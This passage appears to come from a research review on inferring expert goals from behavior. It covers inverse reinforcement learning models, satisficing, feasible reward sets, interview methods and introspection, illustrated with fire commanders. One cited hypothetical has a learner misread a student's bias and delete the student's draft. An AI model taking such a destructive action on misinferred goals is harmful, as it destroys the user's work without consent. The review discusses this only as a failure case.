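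*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* describes a search process that helps explain why. An option c comes to mind at random, with probabilities given by q. The agent accepts it for certain if its reward r(c) meets a target T, and otherwise with probability exp(β(r(c) − T)). If the agent rejects it, another option comes to mind. This sounds much like how a recognition-primed expert decides, and it produces the weighted formula exactly, provided T is at least as high as the reward of the best option.

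In the example, the lowest target that qualifies is 9. An expert with this target would accept A only about 14 percent of the times it came to mind, and would go through nearly six ideas on average before acting, which is a longer search than commanders describe. If the target is instead 6, the expert's real aspiration level, the expert accepts either A or B whenever it comes to mind. The odds of A over B are then 18 to 1 whichever is better, so choosing A is no evidence about their order. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* rules out targets below the best option, such as the one Simon's satisficer has, because they violate its assumptions about search. The weighted formula therefore improves on the original by allowing for what comes to mind first, but it still doesn't describe someone who stops at good enough.

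### Where the weights could come from

The weighted model is only as good as its weights. Taking the logarithm of the odds between two options shows why:

log (P(A) / P(B)) = β (r(A) − r(B)) + log (q(A) / q(B))

As with the default pull in Xing's model, the learner can infer only the sum of the two terms on the right from choices in a single type of situation. To separate the terms, it needs some independent idea of what makes an action typical.

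One possibility is that typical actions are those an expert expects to work. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, study people who start with beliefs about their options and must expend effort to learn more. These people's choices follow the noisy-rational formula with a weight on each option. The weights favor options that looked promising beforehand and do not depend on how good each option is on the occasion. As learning takes more effort, prior beliefs matter more and actual payoffs less. If the person cannot tell the options apart in advance, the weights are equal and the ordinary noisy-rational model holds.

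In this theory, an option's weight reflects how often the person expects to take it across all the situations that might arise. If a captain's expectations match the fires he actually gets, a researcher with a long record of those fires could estimate the weights by counting how often he took each option. But the captain's goals helped to produce those counts. Going inside may be typical for him partly because it tends to save people and he wants to save them. A learner that treated q as mere habit would ignore this evidence about his goals.

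Experience could produce similar weights without deliberate calculation. *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors* (Grau-Moya, 2015) gives a rule that a decision-maker facing many environments can use to adjust its starting behavior from samples, and shows that this behavior converges to the best one for that mix of environments. If fireground experience works like this, typicality contains a summary of what has served the expert's goals.

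Typicality could also come from mere exposure. In Engh (2025), *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, people who find it hard to identify their options tend toward the most common characteristics. Fire crews had stopped thinking of rope as a main rescue tool, and a commander trained among them would give it little weight regardless of his goals. His weights would then be evidence about his training, and a learner trying to infer his goals should discount them.

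Statistics can separate weights from rewards only under favorable conditions. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models*, study what researchers can learn from choice data when they know neither people's prior beliefs nor their payoffs. Researchers can learn very little if they know little about the model's structure and observe no factor that affects only one part of it. With enough variation of the right kind, they can recover the systematic part of the payoffs even if they don't know the beliefs. The beliefs themselves are harder to recover when people differ in ways researchers cannot observe.

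For a fire commander, a useful factor would change how well an action works without changing how readily it comes to mind. The position of the woman on the overpass is a better candidate than whether a house is empty, because an empty house could be a different type of situation with its own typical action. The woman's position made the standard harness unsafe, but the commander still thought of the harness first. If a learner saw him use the harness on people who were face up and avoid it on people who were face down, it could attribute the difference to the risks he was trying to avoid. However, few commanders will carry out enough rescues of this kind for a learner to see both cases.

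## The view that the demonstrator model should follow how people decide

Supporters of a third view would start with a model of how people decide and use it to infer their goals. Typicality weights represent which options an expert thinks of first, but the weighted formula still doesn't describe someone who stops at the first acceptable option.

### Writing biases in, or learning them

Researchers began with biases that psychologists had already described. In 2016, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman published a method for inferring preferences from people who are short-sighted or who discount the future hyperbolically. A hyperbolic discounter prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 may take the $100 rather than wait a day for the $110. Other methods allowed for attitudes to risk or false beliefs about what an action will do.

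All of these methods depend on the researcher picking the right bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. A learner that attributed the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

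Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner, the part of a person that turns goals into actions, from data. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning both the planner and the reward from behavior alone, so the method needs further assumptions. Both versions of it assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One version is also given the person's true reward on some of the tasks. It trains a neural network to reproduce the person's moves on those tasks, then freezes the network and adjusts the reward on new tasks until the network's moves match the person's. The other version is given no rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal. It starts with a network that imitates a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

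They tested both versions on simulated demonstrators moving around small grids. One demonstrator was optimal, one short-sighted, one overconfident and one underconfident, and two were different kinds of hyperbolic discounter. Another six were the same with random noise added. The score was the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward. Assuming everyone was optimal gave 67 percent on average, and assuming noisy rationality gave about 80. The learned planners scored about 90 percent when the learner was given some rewards and 86 when it was given none.

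However, a neural network is only an approximate planner, and the approximation reduced the reward recovered. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner recovered 98.1 percent of the reward, against 86 to 87 percent for the learned planners. The exact planner also beat both learned planners on all five biased demonstrators without noise, even though it didn't account for their biases. But it was much less robust, recovering less than 9 percent of the reward for two of the noisy demonstrators. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need a middle ground between flexible data-driven methods and what is already known about human biases.

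One of their results suggests that such methods shouldn't be judged by how well they predict. The version that adjusted the planner and rewards together, without starting from a perfect planner, was the best at predicting the optimal demonstrator's moves on new grids. It got 72 percent of them right, but its inferred rewards were worth only 2.6 percent of the maximum. The exact planner's rewards were worth 98 percent, but it predicted only 26 percent of the moves, partly because a grid often has several equally good moves.

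The assumption of a single planner would also be doubtful for experts. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks, because they use rules of thumb specific to each. A fire captain may recognize a house fire at once but have to work out a highway rescue step by step.

### Behavior the expert would accept

More recent methods don't try to learn the whole planner. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, a different group, go back to Simon and assume only that a demonstration was good enough for the person who gave it. They write an aspiration as a limit on cost:

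cost_w(ξ) < ν

Here ξ is a stretch of behavior, w is a set of weights on different kinds of cost, and ν is the most cost the person will accept. A person can have several aspirations at once, some covering only part of the task, and behavior is acceptable if it meets them all. Aspirations can also change between demonstrations as the person gains experience, gets tired or faces different weather. Most methods for inferring rewards assume one fixed standard.

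The learner never finds out what the aspirations are. It relies on the fact that if its own behavior costs less than the demonstration in every respect, anyone who accepted the demonstration should accept the new behavior too. The measure of how far it is from this is called subdominance:

subdominance = Σ max(0, α_k (f_k(ξ) − f_k(ξ̃)) + 1), where the sum runs over every kind of cost k

The learner's behavior ξ has cost f_k(ξ), and the demonstration ξ̃ has cost f_k(ξ̃). A term reaches zero only when the learner's cost is lower than the demonstration's by at least 1/α_k, so the number α_k sets the required margin.

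Suppose a captain's rescue takes 4 minutes and exposes his crew to 6 minutes of danger, and both α's are 1. A plan with 3 minutes of rescue and 5 of danger has a subdominance of 0. A plan with 2 minutes of rescue and 8 of danger scores 0 for rescue time and 3 for danger, for a total of 3. A captain who cared mainly about speed might prefer the second plan, but the learner isn't given his weights, so it can't rely on that preference.

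Shah and colleagues prove that behavior with zero subdominance meets all of the demonstrator's aspirations for the task as a whole. The proof assumes that the learner has the right list of costs and that more of any cost never makes the person happier. They also show that, under some technical conditions, if the best policy fails to clearly beat 20 of 100 demonstrations on at least one cost, it should be acceptable for at least 80 percent of new demonstrations on average. To find such a policy, they use subdominance as the penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning.

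They tested the method on five simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and making a robot walk. For each task they collected 100 demonstrations from a deliberately mediocre program. They scored each trained policy by dividing how often it was certain to be acceptable by how often one demonstration would have been certain to satisfy the standard behind another. The main version of their method, focused satisficing, scored between 1.03 and 2.64, depending on the task. T-REX, a method that infers a reward from ranked demonstrations, never scored above 0.04. On the pole task, T-REX kept the pole upright almost perfectly but slid the cart around much more than the demonstrations did. A third method, which trains a policy to be indistinguishable from the demonstrator, beat focused satisficing on two tasks and scored zero on two others.

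Results with people were weaker. When non-experts landed the spacecraft with a game controller, their average score was 173. The main version of the method reached 193, but the other four versions scored between −487 and 6. All of the established methods had negative scores.

A method like this could have improved on the highway rescue without determining what the commander wanted. If tying a rope to the woman's wrists was as quick as using the ladder belt and safer for everyone, it was the better choice, since speed and safety were what mattered. A learner that found the rope method would not have to decide whether choosing the belt reflected a mistake or a preference, a distinction Christiano considers very hard to draw.

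The method is much less useful when goals conflict. If a captain can protect his crew only by giving up the building, no plan beats his on both counts, and the learner cannot determine which he would rather give up. The method produces a policy but no description of the goal. The researcher also has to supply the list of costs and the assumption that each is bad. If a house has to burn longer so that a crew can search it, the researcher must already have decided that both the fire damage and the delay in the search count as costs.

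### Keeping every reward that fits

Instead of describing how experts fall short of the best behavior, a researcher can state only how far short they fall. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assign each demonstrator a limit, ε, on the reward given up. The learner keeps every reward function r under which the demonstrator stays within the limit:

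max r·d′ − r·d ≤ ε, where the maximum is over every possible way of behaving, d′

d is the share of time the demonstrator spends on each action in each situation, with the distant future weighted less. The product r·d is then the average reward. The rewards are never negative and add up to 1, since otherwise ε would have no fixed scale. With several demonstrators, the learner keeps only the reward functions that pass the test for every demonstrator.

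This works well for the expert who always picks A when the true values of A, B and C are 7, 9 and 4. Scaled to add up to 1, the values are 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20, so the expert loses 0.10 by choosing A instead of B. If ε is 0.10, the learner keeps every reward function that puts A within 0.10 of the best action. These include the true rewards and a version with the values of A and B swapped, and seeing the expert choose A more often would not rule out either one.

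Now suppose we add a second expert who has the same goals but trained elsewhere, always picks B, and has an ε of 0.05. Under the swapped rewards, this expert would be giving up 0.10, which is more than ε allows, so the learner discards those rewards. It still can't rule out that A is better than B by 0.05 or less. If the second expert had always picked A instead, the learner would not have ruled out any more rewards, unless someone had declared a smaller ε for this expert than for the first.

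Kim and colleagues prove the general rule. A new demonstrator narrows the set if and only if their ε is smaller than the most they could be giving up under some reward function still in the set. They also offer a condition based on coverage, which is easier to check and is enough by itself to narrow the set:

ε′ < α / |Z|

Z is the set of situation-action pairs earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the share of time the new demonstrator spends outside Z. If the earlier demonstrators visited 20 pairs and the new one spends 10 percent of the time outside Z, ε′ must be below 0.005. That limit is strict, but the rewards are also small, since they sum to 1 over all pairs.

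Experts who trained together will add little coverage. If every captain in a department takes the hose through the front door, α is close to zero however many captains the learner watches. Captains from a department with different doctrine would help more, as would a commander old enough to think of rope first. But the method assumes that all the demonstrators have the same goals. Two departments may fight fires differently because they value buildings differently, and the learner would then be trying to fit a single reward function to both.

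Two further theorems say how close the learner can get to the right answer. Both measure the error by how much reward truly optimal behavior could appear to give up under a reward function that is still in the set. According to the first, the error is at most

‖d − d*‖₁ + ε

where d* is the optimal behavior and d is the behavior of any demonstrator, or any mixture of demonstrators with their ε's averaged in the same way. So the learner does well if somebody, or some blend of people, is nearly optimal.

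The second theorem holds even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. Suppose a wrong reward function makes the optimal behavior look more than δ short of the best. The learner can discard it if some demonstrator is already within δ of their declared limit under a right reward function, and switching to the wrong one makes that demonstrator look worse compared with the optimal behavior. The switch then puts the demonstrator over the limit, which rules out the wrong reward function. If such a demonstrator exists for every reward function that is wrong by more than δ, the remaining error is at most δ.

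Standard estimators have no such guarantee. In a counterexample by Kim and colleagues, one demonstrator takes the better of two actions almost every time, and several others always take the worse one. The others have an ε of 1, so they remove no reward functions from the set. But a noisy-rational learner, with a β for each demonstrator fixed in advance, adds up the evidence from all of them. By the paper's formula, if β is 1 for everyone, two bad demonstrators are enough for the learner to rate the worse action higher by at least half of the largest possible margin. The error remains no matter how close to perfect the good demonstrator is. Estimators that learn from rankings, such as T-REX, fail on a similar counterexample.

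In their simulations, up to 20 demonstrators crossed a grid with 20 portals, and each knew how to use only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the error of the feasible-set method fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while that of the noisy-rational method stayed around 0.55. Kim and colleagues also tested a small language model on arithmetic problems, with five simulated demonstrators who could each use one of five tools. With all five demonstrators, the scores the model learned through their method ranked a correct solution above one with a mistake 75 percent of the time. The noisy-rational method averaged 32 percent, worse than guessing.

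ε would be hard for anyone to declare for a fire commander, because it is measured in units of the true reward, which the learner is trying to find. The demonstrator model rules out very little if ε is too large, and the learner may reject the true reward if ε is too small, as it would with an ε of 0.05 for the expert who always picks A. The commander on the overpass realized only afterwards that he could have used a rope, so he could hardly have said in advance how far short he would fall. A panel of senior officers might rate him, but they would judge by their own idea of a good rescue, and so would in effect tell the learner about the reward. Kim and colleagues accept that ε may be unknown and suggest tuning it, starting with large values and reducing them while watching how the learner performs.

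A set of reward functions also isn't yet an answer, because it can include useless ones, such as one that gives every action the same value. From the set, Kim and colleagues choose the reward function that most favors the demonstrators over a poor baseline, such as acting at random. If the learner has seen only an expert who always picks A, this rule puts all of the reward on A. The set correctly left open whether A is the better action, but the rule settles that question in favor of whatever the expert habitually does.

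### Looking ahead by different amounts

Of the three recent methods, only the last relies mainly on data from people. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used two computer tasks. In one, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross a series of roads on foot without being hit by a car. In the other, with data from an earlier study, 47 people tried to overtake traffic on a highway. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that people look only a limited way ahead, and that how far depends on the situation. For example, people may plan less deeply under time pressure. The standard method instead assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future.

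Their method gives each participant one reward function and several planners. On the pedestrian task, the planners add up the reward over the next 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps, and on the highway task over 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. Each planner uses a learned estimate for whatever comes later. A separate network, the router, looks at the current situation s and decides how much weight to give each planning depth h:

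P(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) π_h(a | s), where the sum runs over the depths h

Here π_h(a | s) is the probability that the planner with depth h takes action a in state s. To learn the reward, the method trains a classifier to tell the participant's actions from the planners'. The reward function is the part of the classifier that scores each action, and the planners then learn to earn that reward.

The method predicted participants' next actions more accurately than the standard method in traffic situations that were not in the training data. Accuracy rose from 0.549 to 0.647 on the pedestrian task and from 0.629 to 0.718 on the highway task. Varying the depth accounts for only part of the gain. A single planner with a fixed depth reached 0.610 and 0.654, and mixing the depths in proportions fixed for each episode gave 0.617 and 0.675.

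Copying the participants directly, without inferring any reward, was more accurate still, at 0.689 and 0.794. But 79.4 percent of the participants' actions on the highway were "idle", so a program that always guessed "idle" would have matched the highway figure and been more accurate than every method that infers a reward.

Replacing the planner changed the inferred rewards only slightly more than rerunning the same method did. Kim and colleagues compared the rewards that their method and the standard one inferred for each participant, and found average correlations of about 0.75 on the pedestrian task and 0.86 on the highway task. Running the same method twice gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.85 on the pedestrian task and 0.83 to 0.88 on the highway task.

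This partly supports the defenders of the noisy-rational model. The standard method's worse predictions suggest that it was wrong about how far ahead people look, yet it inferred much the same reward. Both rewards also reflected more than how often people took each action. Across ten kinds of traffic situation in the pedestrian task, both methods gave stepping forward a higher reward than waiting, although participants waited more often in six of them. This makes sense, because people who want to cross a road spend much of their time waiting for a gap.

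The support is limited, though. Two methods can agree and both be wrong, and Kim and colleagues say they don't treat the inferred reward as the true one. Both methods also use noisy-rational planners, so the comparison tests only how far ahead those planners look. It doesn't test whether foresight varies with the situation, because the method gives every depth equal weight while learning the reward and fits the router only afterwards, with the reward frozen. Kim and colleagues tried training everything together, but this predicted actions less well.

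They compared the inferred depths with questionnaire responses to look for outside evidence that the depths are meaningful. Participants whose depth varied less across situations reported more anxiety, but this link was weaker and no longer statistically significant after controlling for task scores. Participants who were more impulsive changed their depth more when a vehicle was near, but this result was clear only on the highway task.

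The paper's "expert trajectories" came from participants who were not field experts. For the pedestrian task, they were adults who answered an advertisement and had five minutes of supervised practice. They had only five actions, all on the keyboard, so nobody could fail to think of one. The method models a limit on how far ahead a person looks along each course of action, which is different from never thinking of the rope.

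### Recognition as a demonstrator model

None of these methods models a demonstrator who recognizes a type of situation and tries out the usual response. Jinil Kim and colleagues don't mention such a demonstrator either in their review of related work, which covers inverse models with short planning horizons, attentional biases and noisy perception. It is unclear whether anyone has used a computer version of the recognition-primed model as a demonstrator model.

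A bare version is easy to write down, and the following sketch is original. Suppose that options come to an expert's mind in typicality order, c₁, c₂ and so on. The expert accepts each with a probability that depends on how far its reward is above or below an aspiration level T:

a(c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ (r(c) − T)))

The number κ says how strictly the expert applies the threshold. To choose the third option, the expert must reject the first two and then accept the third:

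P(c₃) = (1 − a(c₁)) (1 − a(c₂)) a(c₃)

A learner with this model would find much weaker evidence for the swapped rewards in an expert who always picks A. With T at 6 and κ at 1, the expert accepts A with probability 0.73 under the true rewards and 0.95 under the swapped ones. Ten choices of A therefore favor the swapped rewards by a factor of about 14, compared with 485 million under the noisy-rational model. With κ at 5, the factor is about 1.07. Fitting κ to the choices helps, whereas fitting β did not, because an expert who never rejects A looks like someone who consistently applies a threshold that A passes. As κ grows, the true and swapped rewards come to predict this behavior equally well.

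The model also lets a learner infer more from unusual choices. A learner that modeled the commander on the overpass as thinking of the harness, then the strap, then the ladder belt could infer from his request for the belt that he had rejected the other two. Given some information about how the harness and strap would have worked on a woman lying face down, it could also infer that he wanted to avoid turning her over.

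The sketch leaves out much of Klein's model, including how experts imagine repairs to an action and change their minds about the type of situation. The learner would also need to know the types of situation, the order of options within each, and the aspiration level. It could infer very little about any of these from an expert who always takes the first option.

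## The view that experts must be asked as well as watched

On this view, researchers must interview experts as well as watch them, because observation alone cannot separate an expert's goals from the expert's training. An interviewer can ask which other options came to mind and how good an option had to be for the expert to accept it.

### Goals that come with the situation

A commander's goals come partly from the situation and can change during an incident, as they did at the laundry-chute fire. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) includes another chief's account of a fire on a highway ramp during the morning rush hour. A tanker truck full of jet fuel had overturned and was burning, with a second tanker about fifty feet behind it. The chief went toward some bystanders who were helping the injured driver away from the wreck. He then had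 his crews set up streams of water to protect themselves before he let them advance on the fire. Once two foam units were at work, he felt the fire was pretty much under control. Then a storm sewer exploded behind him because burning fuel had got into the sewers. He called for more crews and gave the sewer fire to the next chief who arrived.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses one set of weights for a whole task, as most reward learning does. As at the laundry-chute fire, fixed weights could still explain what the chief did, but only if the learner knows what he believed at each moment. He went toward a burning tanker with another one close by. He said he had just "breathed a sigh of relief" because the burning truck had split lengthwise, which made an explosion less likely than if it had split in half. An observer who saw the split but didn't know what he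 concluded from it could mistake his approach for indifference to his own life.

### What an hour of training can change

Cohen-Hatton and Honey (2015), in *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue*, tested whether a short course could get experienced British fire commanders to plan more explicitly. The argument drawn from their results below is this report's own, because they were not studying goal inference.

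Forty-eight commanders from 11 fire services volunteered for the first experiment, and all finished except two who got motion sickness. Cohen-Hatton and Honey randomly assigned them to about an hour of standard or goal-oriented training. Both groups watched film of a car trapped in floodwater and said after each clip what they would do next. The standard group followed current practice. The goal-oriented group learned to check, before acting, what they were trying to achieve, what they expected to happen, and whether the benefits were worth the risks.

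Within an hour, each commander put on a headset and took charge of three incidents in virtual reality: a house fire with a child inside, a road collision, and a fire in a dumpster behind a shop. Cohen-Hatton and Honey used video to classify what the commander was doing as assessing the situation ("There's smoke issuing"), forming a plan, or giving orders. They worked out how often assessment led to a plan and how often it led straight to orders.

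After standard training, it led straight to orders more often than not, as it had when Cohen-Hatton and other colleagues filmed commanders at real incidents. After goal-oriented training, it led to a plan more often than not. The researchers repeated the comparison with real crews on a training ground, and then at a live fire in a disused building. In both places the standard group again tended to go straight to orders, while the goal-oriented group was about equally likely to plan first. Goal-oriented training also increased how often commanders mentioned goals and, in two of the three experiments, how often they anticipated what would happen next:

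| Test | Commanders | Average mentions of goals (standard / goal-oriented) | Average signs of anticipation (standard / goal-oriented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality, three incidents | 46 | 7.7 / 16.3 | 5.0 / 11.8 |
| Training ground, three incidents | 10 | 9.6 / 24.4 | 3.2 / 4.8 (not significant) |
| Live burn, one house fire | 24 | 4.6 / 8.8 | 0.9 / 4.9 |

Because training was assigned at random, the two groups should have started with the same goals on average, at least in the larger experiments. (The training-ground test had only five commanders in each group, so it could easily have been unbalanced.) Yet the groups behaved differently. A learner that saw the footage without knowing about the training might attribute the difference to goals and conclude, for example, that one group cared more about the risk to its crews, when those commanders had simply learned that day to check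 for it.

The experiments don't show that a learner would make this mistake if it saw only the orders. Much of the difference was in how the commanders talked, and Cohen-Hatton and Honey say they don't know whether the decisions themselves changed. One surprise built into the incidents was a sudden rise in temperature that endangered firefighters while somebody still needed rescuing. A learner might find out from such a moment how a commander weighs one life against another, but the researchers compared how quickly the groups responded to the surprises, not what they ordered. They found no significant difference in speed. They also did the classifying themselves, and although they agreed on over 95 percent of a sample, they don't mention concealing which group each commander was in.

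A defender of inferring goals from behavior could reply that the training did change the commanders' goals, or at least which goals they had in mind. The commanders had just spent an hour on a course about goals, and they then mentioned goals about twice as often. In Klein's model, the goals that guide an action are the ones the situation brings to mind, so the behavior would still have reflected the commanders' goals.

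The counts can't settle this, because the standard groups may have had the same goals in mind without mentioning them. But anyone who makes this reply grants much of the opposing view. An hour of slides is unlikely to have changed how much a commander values a child's life compared with a firefighter's. If it changed which of these values came to mind, the goals a learner inferred from watching the commanders would partly reflect their most recent lesson.

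Merker and colleagues have a version of the noisy-rational model that can express the difference, although they apply it to robots. It gives each feature its own rationality parameter:

P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + … + βₖθₖφₖ(τ))

Here τ is a whole course of behavior, and φ₁(τ) measures its first feature, such as a robot's distance from a laptop. θ₁ is how much that feature matters to the person, and β₁ is how consistently the person attends to it. Goal-oriented training may have raised the β for risk without changing the θ. As before, the learner can infer only the product of β and θ. If one β covers every feature, the learner can still infer how much the person values one feature relative to another, but if each feature has its own β, it needs further information to do so.

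### Going back over an incident

Klein and MacGregor's interview technique, the critical decision method, grew out of studies of fire commanders, including the 1985 interviews. An interviewer takes an expert through one past incident several times, asking for more detail each time. Interviews with fire officers took about two hours.

First the interviewer and the officer choose an incident, preferably from the last three months, that was hard enough for experience to matter. Incidents with mistakes are especially useful. The officer tells the whole story from the alarm onward, with as few interruptions as possible. They then build a timeline of what happened, what the officer knew and what he ordered, which helps expose gaps and contradictions.

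Next, the interviewer goes back through the timeline and asks what the officer noticed, how he understood the situation, what he was trying to achieve, and when any of this changed. Then, for each decision point in turn, the interviewer asks what other options the officer considered, how he chose, whether he was following a rule, and how conscious he was of making a decision at all. The interviewer also asks hypothetical questions, such as what a less experienced officer might have done, or what would have happened if the officer had not acted.

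Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, gives a shorter version for researchers who are new to a field. The expert describes the most recent problem they handled, including the goals and what they did, then corrects a timeline of the events and answers questions about each step.

An interview can uncover cues that wouldn't appear in a record of decisions or an official manual. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting how many floors of the downtown buildings she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., she expected pilots to be grounded until after lunch.

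Interviews also reveal rejected options, such as the harness and the strap on the highway overpass. For a learner, this is information about the choice set. Take the invented expert who always picks A, although B is worth more. If the expert says that only A came to mind, and the learner believes it, the learner can remove B and C from the choice set, and picking A is no longer evidence about their value. Even a doubtful answer helps. Suppose the learner thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the answer is right and a 20 percent chance that the expert really made a noisy-rational choice among all three:

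P(A | true rewards) ≈ 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.12 ≈ 0.82

P(A | false rewards) ≈ 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.88 ≈ 0.98

Each choice of A now favors the false rewards by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 7.4 before the interview.

Some of the answers help show whether an action came from training. In their analysis of city fires, Klein and MacGregor distinguish three kinds of options: standard ones, which officers learn from a course or a manual; typical ones, which any officer of similar ability would think of in that situation; and constructed ones, which the officer had to devise. A learner could treat a standard option mainly as evidence about the fire department, and a constructed one as better evidence about the officer.

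The method was not designed for inferring rewards, though, and it leaves out some of what a learner would need. The interviewer asks what the officer was trying to achieve, but not how much risk to a crew he would accept to save a building. Interviewers also pick unusual incidents, because much of an expert's routine knowledge is automatic and hard to describe. They therefore avoid everyday fires, where an officer's goals are likely to be hardest to tell apart from his training.

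### Telling people what the learner is missing

Merker and colleagues automate a small part of the conversation. They imagine someone guiding a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a nearby laptop at varying distances. The learner can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was just busy with the cup.

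Their system first measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations, since a feature that someone controls carefully should vary little. It compares this variation with that of simulated demonstrators who do or don't attend to the feature, and identifies the features that the person most likely neglected. The robot then tells the person that it is uncertain about, for example, how to handle the distance to the laptop, and the person gives more demonstrations with this in mind. To infer the reward, the system sets a high β for the distance to the laptop in the new demonstrations and for the other features in the old ones.

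In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people gave extra demonstrations after three kinds of request. The robot either named the feature it was uncertain about, showed the path it would take by itself, or simply asked for more demonstrations. Everybody already knew the four objectives, which were to keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from the laptop, and away from people. On a normalized scale, the inferred reward improved by 0.021 on average when the robot named the feature, and got worse by 0.016 when it showed its path and by 0.018 when it simply asked for more.

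Most of this difference seems to come from how the system used the demonstrations. It applied its special weighting only after explanations, because only then did it have information about what people had been asked to attend to. Without the weighting, the inferred reward got worse by 0.017 even after explanations. With the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. People who received explanations overwhelmingly reported emphasizing the feature the robot had named, whereas those who had only seen its path often misidentified the problem. But the gain depended on the system having information about what people were trying to show. This supports the case for asking, since the same movements were more useful when combined with that information.

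In this exchange, however, the person answers with movements and never gives a reason. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could first ask whether a feature matters at all.

The system's test for what to ask about would also fail on expert routines. A captain who always takes the hose through the front door, because his department does, would show almost no variation in which door he used. The system would infer that he was carefully controlling this choice and would not ask about it. The test is better suited to finding goals that people forgot to demonstrate than to finding habits that look like goals.

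### Whether behavior can reveal an expert's values

Yuan (2026), in *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour*, makes a more sweeping claim, that behavior alone can never reveal the thinking and values behind an expert's judgment. In Yuan's model, experts face constraints C, such as materials, rules and deadlines. They also have commitments I, such as to tradition or to innovation. When an expert can't satisfy all of these commitments at once, the result is a tension T. By resolving such tensions again and again, the expert develops stable values V, which guide the action A:

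T = f(C, I), V = g(T), A = h(V)

Yuan concludes that an observer can't work back from the action to the values behind it, because the action comes at the end of the chain, but the equations don't imply this. If every set of values led to a different action, an observer who knew h could identify the values. The conclusion holds only if at least two sets of values lead to the same action, and Armstrong and Mindermann make that case more rigorously with their theorem.

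Yuan illustrates the model with two invented jade carvers who work on 12 kinds of stone, which differ in their cracks, color and shape. One carver treats a crack as a natural feature to follow, and the other treats it as a defect to remove. Their choices differ at 68 percent of the steps. Yuan designed these differences to result from the carvers' different priorities, so their behavior does give an observer some evidence about their values. Yuan says that similar actions can also come from different reasoning, but the illustration doesn't include an example.

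Yuan presents the framework as conceptual. It has not been empirically validated and doesn't yet include a standard procedure for identifying an expert's tensions from interviews. Still, interviewers could use it to add a question about which commitments conflicted, since an action shows only how the conflict ended.

### Whether experts know their own reasons

All of this assumes that people can say why they acted. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. When people explain their behavior, they often rely on a theory about what would plausibly cause it.

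One of their examples is an experiment by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, in which people took increasingly strong electric shocks. Some had first taken a dummy pill that they thought would cause palpitations and trembling. Shocks also cause these symptoms, so these people could blame the pill for them, and they tolerated four times as much current as the others. But only 3 of the 12 who took the pill said that they had blamed it for their symptoms. A typical participant suggested that building radios as a boy might have got him used to shocks. When the experimenter explained the theory, participants usually found it interesting and thought it probably applied to other people.

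In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart to reach at once. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he knew from other tests didn't help. All of them said that the twirling had helped them and that the moving cord had not.

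Nisbett and Wilson think that people's reports of why they acted are accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. A woman trapped upstairs is both, so a captain who says he went inside to save her may well be right. But a captain who went inside out of routine would find the same explanation plausible and might sincerely give it. An interview may therefore fail to distinguish goals from routine, just as observation does.

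The field researchers reply indirectly. Klein and MacGregor cite Nisbett and Wilson on the risk that "why" questions encourage people to describe reasoning they never did. Their own interviews ask for reasons, but start from events. Officers first tell the story in their own way, then use a timeline to go over it from more than one point in time. Going over events this way has helped eyewitnesses remember more accurately. Klein and MacGregor also say people remember critical incidents well even after a year or more, because the incidents were vivid and people have thought and talked about them since.

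This is a reasonable defense of an officer's memory for what happened. But Nisbett and Wilson doubt that people knew the causes of their behavior in the first place, and a good memory doesn't answer that doubt. Talking about an incident may even make the officer's account less accurate, if the officer settles on the version that makes the most sense to listeners. Klein and MacGregor acknowledge that the cues behind recognition-based decisions were particularly hard to identify, because officers were less conscious of them.

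Others have questioned the evidence against self-reports. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls Nisbett and Wilson's review selective and incomplete, and argues that their data do not hold up once one accounts for the cues experiments give participants about what is expected of them.

Experts can also answer some questions more reliably than others. Nisbett and Wilson quote an older view that people are conscious of the results of their thinking but not of the process. An option that came to mind is a result, so the commander on the overpass should be better able to say whether he thought of a rope than why he settled on the belt. Knowing whether he thought of a rope is also very useful to a learner, because it helps establish the choice set.

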